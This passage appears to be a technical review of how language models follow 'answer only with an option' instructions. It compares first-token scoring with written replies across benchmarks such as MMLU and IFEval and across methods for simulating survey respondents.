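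The mismatch rate is a lower limit on how often models disobey the instruction. The researchers used greedy decoding, so a model that replies with a bare "C" must have given C a higher probability than any other token, and first-token scoring will pick C too. A mismatch therefore normally means that the reply opened with something else. But a reply like "Sure! I would answer C" also breaks the instruction, and it counts as a match if C was the most probable letter for the first token.

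Llama 2 may be an exception. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, reports that these models begin every reply with a space token. The answer letter then comes second, so even a reply that follows the instruction could count as a mismatch.

With the medium instruction, the results on MMLU were:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, written reply | Accuracy, first token |
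|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

On the survey questions, mismatch rates for Llama 2 ranged from 66.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. Switching from the "low" to the "high" instruction reduced mismatch in every model except Mistral 7B v0.2. The "high" instruction is less strict than the "medium" one, though, because a model that starts with a letter may still add a paragraph of explanation. That opening letter is exactly what first-token scoring reads, so the improvement shows that the wording suits the scoring method, but not that it produces shorter replies.

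The sample question produced more mismatches than the high instruction in five of the six models. Llama 2 70B seems to have copied the sample. First-token scoring gave C about 85% of the time, compared with about 32% under the high instruction, while its written answers were more evenly spread. When the researchers changed the sample answer to "A/B/C", both the first-token scores and the written answers shifted towards A and B. An example meant to show the format can also suggest an answer, which is a serious problem for opinion questions.

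Refusals caused many of the mismatches. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the survey questions, while the 70B model refused fewer than 10%. Stricter wording generally reduced refusals, though not for Llama 2 7B. These figures count both replies in which the model declined to answer and replies that selected "Refused", one of the survey's listed options. A model that gives the letter for "Refused" has obeyed the format instruction, so the refusal rate does not measure how often models break the format.

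The researchers also print replies to the medium instruction. In one, the model opens with "Sure!" and gives both the letter and the text of the option. In another, it picks two options and defends both at length. A simple search for an option letter found the right answer in 55% of the labelled replies on average, and in only 25% of those from Llama 2 7B. An evaluator who relied on the instruction and a basic parser would have lost or misread much of the data.

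### Written answers under rewording

*Look at the Text* tests whether the written answer or the first token is more stable when the question changes in ways that should not matter. It gave the medium instruction to Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Google's Gemma 7B on MMLU. In preliminary tests, the instruction needed the words "single letter", because models asked only to choose an option tended to repeat its text.

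Gemma still began most replies with "Answer:" before the letter. The extra word would barely bother a human reader, but it moves the letter to a later position. Gemma's accuracy was 30.2% under first-token scoring and 50.8% when its written answers were scored.

To test stability, the researchers added typos, swapped letters or words in the question, and reordered the options. They measured how much the answers varied with entropy:

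$$H = -\sum_i P(A_i)\log_2 P(A_i)$$

Here $P(A_i)$ is the share of runs that gave answer $A_i$. Entropy is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if two answers each come up half the time.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Words swapped: first token | Words swapped: text | Options reordered: first token | Options reordered: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
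| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

For Mistral, which usually obeyed, it made little difference whether the answer was taken from the first token or the written text. For the other three, the written answer was clearly steadier. When the researchers also added three options to each question ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know"), the first-token answer changed on up to almost 70% of questions for Llama 2 and Gemma, far more often than the written answer. For Mistral, both changed on about a quarter of questions.

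Written answers are stable partly because some of them are refusals. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios, so the researchers' measure of bias towards particular letters was exactly zero for that subject, even though the model had given no answers. The result still supports reading the text, because first-token scoring would have assigned a letter to each refusal without any sign that the model had refused.

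### IFEval and its fixed-answer instruction

The best-known benchmark for instruction following is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. One type, "Choose From" (called "constrained response" in later work), tells the model to answer with one of the listed options. This type is the closest to an instruction to give only the answer, although its wording doesn't include "only".

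IFEval scores replies in two ways. Strict scoring checks the reply as it stands. Loose scoring also checks versions with the first line, the last line, the bold and italic markers, or any combination of these removed, and the reply passes if any version does. Zhou and colleagues added loose scoring to forgive harmless extras such as "Sure, here it is:" at the start. The strict score is the relevant one for an evaluator who wants a bare option, because such extras then count as failures.

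GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.1% and 47.0%. These totals aren't good estimates for the fixed-answer type, because they also include instructions like using a given letter a set number of times.

Zhou and colleagues give no separate accuracy for the fixed-answer type, "Choose From", because they report results by group and this type shares a group with five others, including bullet points and the JSON data format. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, reports on the type separately, but gives only the change in accuracy when models wrote thinking tokens before replying. The change was close to zero across five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. This could mean that the models nearly always obeyed, or that they failed about as often with thinking as without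 it.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) reports scores by instruction group for a version of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model scored 94.2% on the "detectable" instructions, which include the format group, compared with 68.6% on length and 81.1% overall. Leaving the format group out of the model's instruction-following training barely affected its final IFEval score, while leaving out length or keywords lowered it the most. Both results suggest that simple format requests are among the easiest in the benchmark.

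*FOFO* (2024), which tests formats used in particular professions, supports the same conclusion. Models scored much higher on IFEval's format instructions than on formats such as a manufacturer's operating procedure, and their scores on IFEval's instructions were much closer together. But a high average across format instructions can hide one type that is difficult, and asking a model to stop after a single letter is different from asking it to add a title.

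Thinking before replying can make a model better or worse at following format instructions, depending on the type of instruction. Senthil Kumar ran each Qwen3 model on the same prompts with thinking on and off, and removed the thinking before scoring. Thinking lowered the pass rate by 8.5 percentage points on nine types of instruction that depend on small details, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase. Much of this drop came from changes in the length of the replies. Among pairs of replies with similar lengths, the drop was 1.6 to 2.3 points. Thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on five types that require counting or organising a whole text.

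Between 10% and 20% of all prompts switched between passing and failing, even though the overall score changed by less than four points. Scores for the fixed-answer type stayed flat, which suggests that thinking doesn't generally stop models from choosing a listed answer. However, IFEval has only about 33 instances of each type on average.

### Newer benchmarks drop the easy instructions

IFEval no longer separates strong models well. By June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed Qwen3.5-27B as the best open-weight model on IFEval, at 95.0%. Pyatkin and colleagues had already reported that models with as few as 2 billion parameters could score above 80%. They argued that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of instruction, and that their skill at following these did not carry over to new types.

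IFBench, a benchmark developed by the institute Ai2, has 58 new constraints in 300 prompts. Many of the constraints are hard by design, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions. In mid-2025, leading models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. According to Ai2 (2026), the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis has since added IFBench to the index it uses to compare models.

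A low IFBench score is weak evidence that a model will ignore "answer only with A, B, C or D". One version of Tülu 3 scored 94.2% on IFEval's detectable instructions, but 35.2% on IFBench's format group and 7.0% on its word constraints. Only the difficulty of the requests had changed. Pyatkin and colleagues give "only answer with yes or no" as an example of a constraint that users add, but they report no score for it.

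Developers of newer tests have a reason to leave such requests out, since a benchmark that every model passes cannot rank them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (2025), which tests format rules when models call software tools, reports removing rules about upper and lower case because models often followed them 90% to 100% of the time. Because the remaining instructions are harder, scores on such benchmarks probably understate how well models handle simple requests.

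Results from coding agents are less reassuring. *Harness-IF* (2026) tests how well twelve agent builds follow instructions in project files, tool descriptions, system prompts and user messages. Compliance was lowest for instructions in a category called output control, both overall and for eleven of the twelve builds, and highest for numerical limits. Excluding user messages, average compliance ranged from 73.6% for instructions in the system prompt to 83.1% for those in tool descriptions.

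The figure for user messages was only 54.5%, but those instructions all went against the model's default behaviour, so it isn't comparable with the other figures. An instruction to give a short answer often goes against a default too, because chat models tend to explain their answers. Still, an agent on a long coding task has many more chances to break an instruction than a model answering one multiple-choice question.

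Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, using a program that rewarded replies for satisfying the stated constraints. The Tülu 3 version's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. But the trained models tended to put the constraint ahead of the task itself, and the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In a multiple-choice test, a model that puts the format first might return just a letter even when none of the options fits.

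### "Reply with only the number"

Ansari's *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, posted in October 2026, comes closest to measuring an answer-only instruction on its own. The paper is mainly about which numbers models choose when asked for a random one, but it also measures how likely each model is to reply with a bare number. The prompt asks for a random integer between 1 and N and ends with "Reply with only the number." Ansari tested 18 lines of open-weight models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, with N set to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 100.

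Ansari calculated the probabilities directly instead of sampling replies. For each number $n$, the calculation multiplies the probability of writing that number by the probability of stopping immediately afterwards. Adding up the results gives the valid mass:

$$\text{valid mass} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} P(n)$$

Valid mass is stricter than option mass, which considers only the first token. A model that writes "17 is my choice" adds to the option mass but not to the valid mass. But Ansari counts a line break as a stop, so a model that writes a number and then explains it on the next line gets full credit.

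Ansari ran each chat model with and without the prefill "Answer: ", with thinking turned off for the Qwen3 models. Otherwise, their first generated token would open the reasoning, and the valid mass would be practically zero. The table gives the valid mass for N = 30 at temperature 1.

| Model | Instruction alone | Instruction and prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.211 | above 0.211 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
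| Qwen3-4B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | above 0.211 | below 0.00005 |

The entries marked "above" follow from Ansari's statement that Qwen3-0.6B without the prefill had the lowest value of the results that passed the 0.10 cut-off. The other ten model lines also lie between 0.211 and 1 in both conditions.

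Five of the models in the table followed the format instruction without constraints on the output. Qwen3-0.6B often started with a preamble instead. Its most probable first tokens were "Sure" (0.407) and "Let" (0.192), so greedy decoding would never produce a bare number, though sampling at temperature 1 would about a fifth of the time. As a check, Ansari sampled 5,000 real replies from the model at temperature 0.7, and 14.4% were bare numbers, close to the calculated 15.0%. Lowering the temperature made bare numbers less common because it raised the probability of "Sure".

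Mistral 7B is the strangest case, because with the prefill it almost stopped complying. After "Answer: " the model was very likely to write a digit (with N = 5, the digit 3 alone had a probability of 0.797), but it almost never ended its reply there. This would look like a success under the first-token validity rate that Cappelletti and colleagues used. That rate suits an evaluator who reads only one token, but not one who needs the complete reply to be a number.

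A model can have a valid mass near zero without writing a paragraph, since a full stop after the number would be enough to fail. Ansari doesn't explain why Gemma 2 2B failed. A small, consistent deviation like this could be the reason, and if so, a slightly less strict parser would accept most of its replies.

The prefill also changed the answer of one model that already followed the format. Qwen3-1.7B had a valid mass of 1.000 in both conditions, but its most probable number was 12 without the prefill (probability 0.807) and 15 with it (0.993). An evaluator who added the prefill as a precaution would have changed the answer without improving the format.

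Ansari also tested base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat models, by giving them two solved examples instead of an instruction. OLMo 2 7B, from Ai2, reached a valid mass of 0.995, but Gemma 3 1B reached only 0.341 and Mistral 7B only 0.027. Some models can therefore produce the right format by continuing a pattern, without any training in following instructions.

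### Asking for the full option text

Evaluators sometimes want a model to answer with the words of an option instead of its letter. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) replaces the letters with identical dashes because models can exploit letters and their positions without understanding the question. It then uses a small language model to match each answer to the most similar option.

They started with a common prompt that tells the model to think step by step and finish with "the answer is X", where X is the correct letter. They replaced X with OPTION and explained that it stood for the correct option, repeated exactly. This made the models less likely to answer with a letter. To reduce letter answers further, they added two sentences, one forbidding any change to the wording and the other saying "Do not write the option letter in your answer." They don't report how much each change contributed.

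Nowak and colleagues then searched the replies of 13 models for the closing phrase. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, ten of the models used it in more than 95% of replies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used it in 91.8%, and two DeepSeek models in 72.8% and 83.8%. The researchers traced most of the DeepSeek failures to formatting faults such as missing spaces.

The search accepted any text after "answer is", so these figures measure how often models used the closing phrase, not how often they copied the option word for word. The prompts also contained solved examples. Ministral 3 8B used the phrase in 97.3% of replies even though it was a base model, so the examples may have contributed as much as the instruction.

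### Model size

No study here tests the answer-only instruction alone while varying only model size within one family. Ansari declines to report size effects because the models also differ in tokeniser, training data and training method, but the study's four Qwen3 models allow a rough comparison. Valid mass jumps from 0.211 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.000, the maximum, at 1.7 billion. These figures come from one prompt with thinking turned off, and the jump might come at a different size for letters or survey scales.

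Llama 2 shows a longer decline in mismatch, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the extra space token and the refusals both affect those figures. The larger models refused less often, which reflects a change in caution as much as in the ability to follow a format.

Senthil Kumar provides the cleanest series for general instruction following. The table gives the share of IFEval prompts on which each model followed every instruction, under strict scoring. Hunyuan is a model family from Tencent.

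| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% |

With thinking off, Qwen3's IFEval score rises by more than 10 points between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but only by about 3 more by 32 billion. Qwen3-1.7B already obeyed Ansari's request for a number almost perfectly, so its 62.5% on IFEval must be mostly due to harder instructions. Model size also made little difference in the results from Nowak and colleagues. Qwen3 used the closing phrase in 98.6% of replies at both 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 used it slightly less often at 27 billion than at 12 billion.

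Differences in training can matter more than size. Gemma 3 1B obeyed the number instruction almost perfectly, while Gemma 2 2B, an older model with twice as many parameters, almost never did. Mistral 7B v0.2 had a lower mismatch rate on MMLU than Llama 2 70B. One of the DeepSeek models that often left out the closing phrase is a retrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It used the phrase in 72.8% of replies, compared with 98.6% for Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B.

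## Eight ways to make models answer survey questions

Some researchers use chat models to simulate survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt and ask the model to predict that person's answer. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting such predictions in a study they posted in October 2025 and published in July 2026. It covers 32 million simulated answers.

The methods that best predicted individual answers asked for a reply in JSON, a common format for structured data, and enforced that format. Limiting the vocabulary without JSON brought smaller gains, and adding a prefill as well barely changed the individual predictions. Every JSON method combined an instruction with a constraint, so the results don't show which made the difference.

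### Surveys, personas and models

Three of the surveys asked how people had voted, one each for the 2016 US presidential election (4,270 respondents) and the German federal elections of 2017 (1,976) and 2025 (6,771). The fourth, the American Trends Panel of 2021, supplied seven questions on social and cultural change and a random sample of 500 respondents. The US election question had three options, the two German ones had nine and ten, and the panel questions had five-point scales. The researchers added the 2025 election because the two older election surveys may have been in the models' training data.

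The system message told the model that it was a political scientist predicting responses. The user's message then described the respondent in the first person, including details such as age, gender, ideology and party. For the US election, this message ended mid-sentence with "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for".

The eight models were Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 32 billion, and Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion. The researchers ran both Qwen3 models with and without thinking, which made ten settings. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

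### What each method adds

| Method | Instruction about the reply | Limit on the output | What counts as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Token Probabilities | Only the most probable option | None | Option probabilities at the first token |
| First-Token Restricted | Same | Only tokens from the options | Same |
| Answer Prefix | Same | Same, after the prefill "My answer is" | Option probabilities after the prefill |
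| Restricted Choice | One option, in JSON | JSON with one permitted option | The option in the JSON |
| Restricted Reasoning | Reasoning, then one option, in JSON | JSON with free reasoning and one permitted option | The option in the JSON |
| Verbalized Distribution | A probability for each option, in JSON | JSON with one number per option | The stated probabilities |
| Open-Ended Classification | None at first | None at first | The option the same model assigns to its text |
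| Open-Ended Distribution | None at first | None at first | The probabilities the same model assigns to its text |

The first three methods use first-token scoring, which compares the options by the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its answer. A vote for Donald Trump could begin with "Don", "donald" or "Tru", so the researchers added up the probabilities of all tokens that stood for the same option. In Verbalized Distribution, the model instead writes the probabilities as numbers in its reply, for example 70% for Clinton and 25% for Trump.

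In the two open-ended methods, the model then classifies its own free text, using Restricted Choice in one method and Verbalized Distribution in the other. The model is prompted to judge whether the text expresses a preference for exactly one option, but the only labels in the prompt are the survey's own options, so a vague text still receives one.

When models can reply freely, they often don't choose a single option. For *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) had four people label replies from several models. The annotators found either no option or more than one in 10% of 1,068 replies to a psychological questionnaire and in 22% of 498 replies to MMLU-Pro questions.

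### Individual respondents and subgroups

The first yardstick is how well the simulated answers match those of individual respondents. Ahnert and colleagues measured this with the macro F1 score. For one option, such as Trump, precision is the share of the model's "Trump" answers that were right, and recall is the share of actual Trump voters that the model identified. The F1 score combines the two:

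$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each option, so a small party counts as much as a large one. Suppose 40% of respondents chose one of three options and a model gives that answer for everybody. Its accuracy is 40%, but its macro F1 is 0.19, because its F1 score is 0.57 on that option and zero on the other two. Invalid replies count as wrong.

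A perfect score isn't possible, because a short description of a person doesn't determine their vote. For example, one respondent was a strong Democrat from California who had voted for Trump. To estimate what was achievable, the researchers trained random forests, a standard statistical prediction method, on the human answers. Restricted Choice and the other JSON methods came close to the random forests' scores on some surveys.

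The second yardstick compares whole subgroups, such as women, residents of one state or people in their thirties. For the elections, the researchers used the total variation distance between the simulated shares $p$ and the human shares $q$:

$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_o |p(o) - q(o)|$$

If 60% of a group voted for one of two candidates and the simulation gives 75%, the distance is 0.15. For the five-point scales, the measure is the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale.

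A method can predict individual answers well and still get the split of answers within the group wrong. Suppose 100 people have the same description and 70 of them voted for Clinton. A method that answers "Clinton" for all of them gets 70 right, the best possible result, but it predicts a unanimous group. A method that gives Clinton a 70% probability for each person gets the same 70 right when its most likely answer is counted, and it also matches the group.

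### What the JSON methods gained

The researchers fitted a regression for each survey to estimate how much each method changed macro F1 compared with First-Token Probabilities, controlling for the model and the format of the option list.

| Method | US 2016 | Germany 2017 | Germany 2025 | American Trends Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Token Restricted | +0.082* | +0.051* | +0.066 | −0.032* |
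| Answer Prefix | +0.013 | +0.069* | +0.059 | −0.021* |
| Restricted Choice | +0.148* | +0.242* | +0.218* | +0.015 |
| Restricted Reasoning | +0.138* | +0.219* | +0.196* | +0.052* |
| Verbalized Distribution | +0.118* | +0.233* | +0.216* | +0.011 |
| Open-Ended Classification | +0.127* | +0.215* | +0.184* | +0.037* |
| Open-Ended Distribution | +0.114* | +0.212* | +0.177* | +0.018* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

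Restricted Choice performed best on all three elections. Asking for reasoning before the answer helped only on the American Trends Panel. The open-ended methods performed nearly as well as Restricted Choice but took orders of magnitude more computing time.

The first row is the cleanest test of a constraint, because First-Token Restricted and First-Token Probabilities use the same instruction, read the same position and differ only in the vocabulary limit. The limit raised the score by 0.05 to 0.08 on the elections and lowered it on the panel. Its gain was more than half of Restricted Choice's gain on the US election, but only between a fifth and a third of it on the German elections.

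In principle, the limit should rarely change an answer, because blocking other tokens doesn't change which option ranks highest. It should mainly help by turning an invalid reply into a valid one when no option appears among the returned tokens.

The losses are harder to explain. They also occur in a second regression, in the appendix, whose main coefficients describe only Llama 8B with the options written out in full. In that case, the limit cut macro F1 from 0.148 to 0.045 on the 2017 German election and from 0.133 to 0.052 on the 2025 one. Scores may fall because the limit excludes spellings such as "donald", which the researchers could otherwise count, and allows short fragments that fit several options.

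Restricted Choice differs from First-Token Restricted in several ways. Its instruction describes the JSON format and lists the options a second time. The fixed opening of the JSON leads up to the answer, much as a prefill does, and the model then produces a whole option instead of a single token. On the German surveys, the prompts for the three token-probability methods also contain the English sentence "You only respond with the most probable answer option" in otherwise German text, while the JSON instructions are in German. The JSON methods gained most on these surveys.

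The format of the option list also matters. For Llama 8B on the US election, plain first-token scoring reached 0.448 when the prompt gave the options as names. Restricted Choice added only 0.019, so at least for this model, JSON helped little when first-token scoring already worked. With lettered options, first-token scoring fell to 0.169, about what a model would get by giving everyone the same answer. On the American Trends Panel, however, letters doubled the first-token score from 0.097 to 0.194.

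### The missing test, and a toolkit that could run it

None of the eight methods uses the JSON instruction without the constraint, or the constraint without an instruction. An evaluator could fill part of this gap with QSTN, the open-source package the researchers used for their simulations. QSTN's *Response Generation & Parsing Tutorial (Without Inference)* shows the instruction each method adds to the prompt. Plain choice and first-token scoring add the same short sentence, while the JSON methods add a longer text that gives the format and the options.

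QSTN's *Inference & Guided Decoding* lists one setting for the instruction in the prompt and two for constraining the output, "constrain_output" and "constrain_answer_options", which are on by default. Turning the constraints off while keeping the JSON instruction would show how much the instruction achieves alone. The package also has a method that limits the reply to the listed options without JSON, which would separate the effect of the JSON format from the effect of enforcing a complete option.

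QSTN also controls how many questions go into one prompt. Kreutner and colleagues tested this with 10.8 million additional answers to 16 questions about how warmly people feel towards groups such as Democrats or Christians. Llama 70B finished the whole run in about an hour and a half with all 16 questions in one prompt and one JSON reply, compared with almost three and a half hours when each question was asked separately. The single prompt also brought the subgroup distributions about 8% closer to the human ones. Some smaller models, including Gemma 3 4B, did better with separate questions.

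### Invalid replies

Ahnert and colleagues counted a reply as invalid if it contained none of the answer options. For methods that produce a distribution, they counted a reply as partially valid if it gave probabilities for only some of the options. The token-probability methods produced invalid replies more often than the others, especially with thinking models, and the researchers say this partly explains those methods' low scores.

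The appendix regression suggests how much this problem could lower scores. With First-Token Probabilities and written-out options, Qwen3 8B scored 0.458 on the US election without thinking and 0.163 with it. Qwen3 32B fell less, from 0.512 to 0.444. Reading the first token after the thinking is right in principle, but if a model puts a line break before its answer, the options may be too improbable at that position to appear among the returned tokens. Invalid replies probably don't fully explain the drops, since both Qwen3 models scored higher with thinking on the American Trends Panel.

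In their analyses of subgroups and stability, the researchers excluded results with more than 10% invalid replies. This keeps parsing failures from distorting the comparison, but it also makes the methods that fail most often look better than they are, because their worst results are left out. Two methods may also have been compared on different sets of models as a result.

### Matching the distribution of a subgroup

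The table shows Kreutner and colleagues' regression results for subgroups, which are easy to compare across surveys. Each number is the change in total variation distance relative to Restricted Choice, so a negative number means a closer match with human respondents. The methods are listed from the worst average match to the best.

| Method | US 2016 | Germany 2017 | Germany 2025 | American Trends Panel |
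|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Token Restricted | +0.064 | +0.220 | +0.234 | −0.005 |
| First-Token Probabilities | −0.003 | +0.147 | +0.194 | −0.049 |
| Answer Prefix | −0.002 | +0.047 | +0.085 | −0.082 |
| Open-Ended Classification | +0.026 | −0.011 | −0.027 | −0.051 |
| Restricted Reasoning | +0.017 | −0.035 | −0.026 | −0.084 |
| Open-Ended Distribution | −0.006 | −0.052 | −0.037 | −0.082 |
| Verbalized Distribution | −0.074 | −0.057 | −0.013 | −0.168 |

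Verbalized Distribution beat Restricted Choice on all four surveys, although its lead on the 2025 German election was not statistically significant. The example of the 100 Clinton and Trump voters suggests that Restricted Choice did worse because it gives only one answer per person and so loses the model's uncertainty, which stated probabilities preserve.

Token probabilities preserve uncertainty too, but they did badly on both German elections, so a distribution helps only if its numbers are reasonable. The vocabulary limit made the match worse on every survey, by 0.04 to 0.07. Some of that difference could come from excluding invalid results, which would remove more bad cases from the unrestricted method.

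Thinking did not consistently help. Averaged over the methods, Qwen3 32B matched subgroups less well with thinking on all three elections but better on the American Trends Panel. Ahnert and colleagues recommend trying the JSON methods first and advise against token probabilities for simulated surveys.

### Why the prefill did less than on knowledge benchmarks

Answer Prefix includes the vocabulary limit, so the effect of the prefill is the difference between Answer Prefix and First-Token Restricted. For individual respondents, that difference is −0.069 on the US election, +0.018 and −0.007 on the German elections, and +0.011 on the panel. By contrast, Cappelletti and colleagues found that on knowledge benchmarks, a prefill raised mean accuracy for every model they tested.

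The prefill did bring subgroup distributions closer to the human ones on all four surveys, by 0.07 to 0.17 compared with the limit alone. It seems to have spread the probabilities more realistically without improving the top choice.

Ahnert and colleagues did not test any of the several possible explanations. Their prompts already told the model to reply only with an option, whereas Cappelletti and colleagues used the prefill without such an instruction. Much of the gain on knowledge benchmarks also came from two Gemma models that always began their answers with "The", and the survey study included no Gemma models.

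Predicting a voter's survey answer also differs from answering an exam question. A model that knows the answer to an exam question may give one letter most of the probability as soon as it reaches the position where the answer goes. A description of a voter often leaves two or more answers plausible, and a prefill can't supply the missing information.

The personas may add to the problem. The US prompt ends with "I voted for", which a candidate's name would complete. The prefill "My answer is" interrupts that sentence, and "my" could refer to the voter or to the political scientist the model is asked to play. This would fit the US election result, where the prefill did the most harm to individual predictions.

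Another possible explanation is that some answer options are several tokens long. If two points on a survey scale share their first token, a prefill doesn't help to separate them. Llama 8B's score on the American Trends Panel doubled with lettered options, which fits this explanation. But "Clinton" and "Trump" start with different tokens, so this can't explain the loss on the US election.

### Stability and model size

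Ahnert and colleagues also checked whether a model gave the same answer for the same person under all four versions of the option list. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average share of answer pairs that agree, and $\bar P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If half of the pairs would agree by chance, a kappa of 0.74 means that 87% agree. The table groups the models by number of parameters and starts with the method that had the lowest agreement among the largest models.

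| Method | 1–3 billion | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Token Probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Answer Prefix | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| First-Token Restricted | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Verbalized Distribution | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Open-Ended Distribution | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Restricted Reasoning | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Restricted Choice | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Open-Ended Classification | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

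With Restricted Choice, agreement rose from 0.18 in the smallest models to 0.49 in the middle group and 0.74 in the largest. So the constraint made small models return permitted answers but did not make those answers reliable. Open-Ended Classification was slightly more consistent at every size.

First-Token Probabilities is the only method that did not improve with model size. Its 0.34 for the smallest models is the highest of any method at that size, but it may rest on few results because invalid replies were excluded. Among the largest models, agreement nearly doubled with the vocabulary limit, from 0.27 to 0.53, but the same exclusion makes it unclear how much of the increase is due to the limit.

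The researchers attribute the low agreement of the token-probability methods to biases towards particular options, such as the one labelled A. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs*, a project summary from the European research network ELLIS, describes the same bias towards A in a study of 43 models.

The three size groups mix model families, but stability also increased with size within each family. A regression over all surveys estimates each model's stability relative to Llama 8B, in standard deviations. Llama rose from −0.48 at 3 billion parameters to +0.97 at 70 billion, and OLMo from −1.31 at 1 billion to −0.39 at 7 billion and +0.85 at 32 billion. Qwen3 without thinking rose from +0.56 at 8 billion to +0.92 at 32 billion.

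Across model families, size is a poor guide to how consistently a model answers. Kreutner and colleagues report how often nine models in earlier experiments gave the same answer when the options were reversed. The share for Llama was 0% at 1 billion parameters, 10% at 3 billion, 8% at 8 billion and 50% at 70 billion. Mistral 7B reached 68%, almost the same as Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro at 69%. Llama 8B was more than 20 times as likely to choose the same option when it was last in the list instead of first.

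## When the scorer reads an answer to a different question

Each prompt in the experiments so far contained one answer instruction. In a paper posted in September 2026, Guo and colleagues tested prompts with two. The first belongs to an exam question that the prompt quotes, and the second tells the model what to do with that question. Some models began by answering the exam question. First-token scoring still returned a score in those cases, but it compared options the model was not about to write.

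A prefill moved most of the probability back to the intended options for all nine models in the main test. It also made the scores more informative, but they were still poor forecasts.

### One prompt, two answer instructions

The prompt gives the model a short note about a text, followed by a multiple-choice question about that text. The model has to estimate how many of 100 readers would answer correctly if they had only the note. The quoted question keeps its own last line, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." The instruction for the estimate comes after that line and permits 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90.

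Evaluators often include the question or answer in the prompt, because a model can't judge it without seeing it. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe the risk that a model asked to translate or proofread a text that looks like an instruction may follow it instead, even if the prompt tells the model to keep its instructions and the text apart.

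In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the note describes a Japanese woman's trip to the United States and ends by stating the correct answer, "A: her English was poor". A reader with this note would almost certainly answer correctly, so a sensible forecast is 90. But Qwen3-4B puts nearly all the probability for its first token on "A", and the five permitted forecasts together get only about 5 in a trillion. Renormalisation multiplies their probabilities by about 200 billion so that they add up to 1, and the forecast the scorer reports looks like any other.

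When Guo and colleagues let Qwen3-4B write freely on 64 such prompts, on 63 of them it followed both instructions in the order they appeared, answering the quoted question first and then immediately giving a permitted forecast. A scorer that looks only at the first token would miss the forecast.

### Option mass before and after a prefill

Option mass can reveal this problem without an answer key. Guo and colleagues set a floor of 0.5 for a model's median option mass. If the median is lower, the model puts most of its probability outside the permitted options on at least half of the prompts.

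The main test used 64 questions from RACE, the reading comprehension benchmark, with the same irrelevant note in every prompt. The prefill was "Out of 100 such readers, about". All the Qwen3 models ran with thinking mode off.

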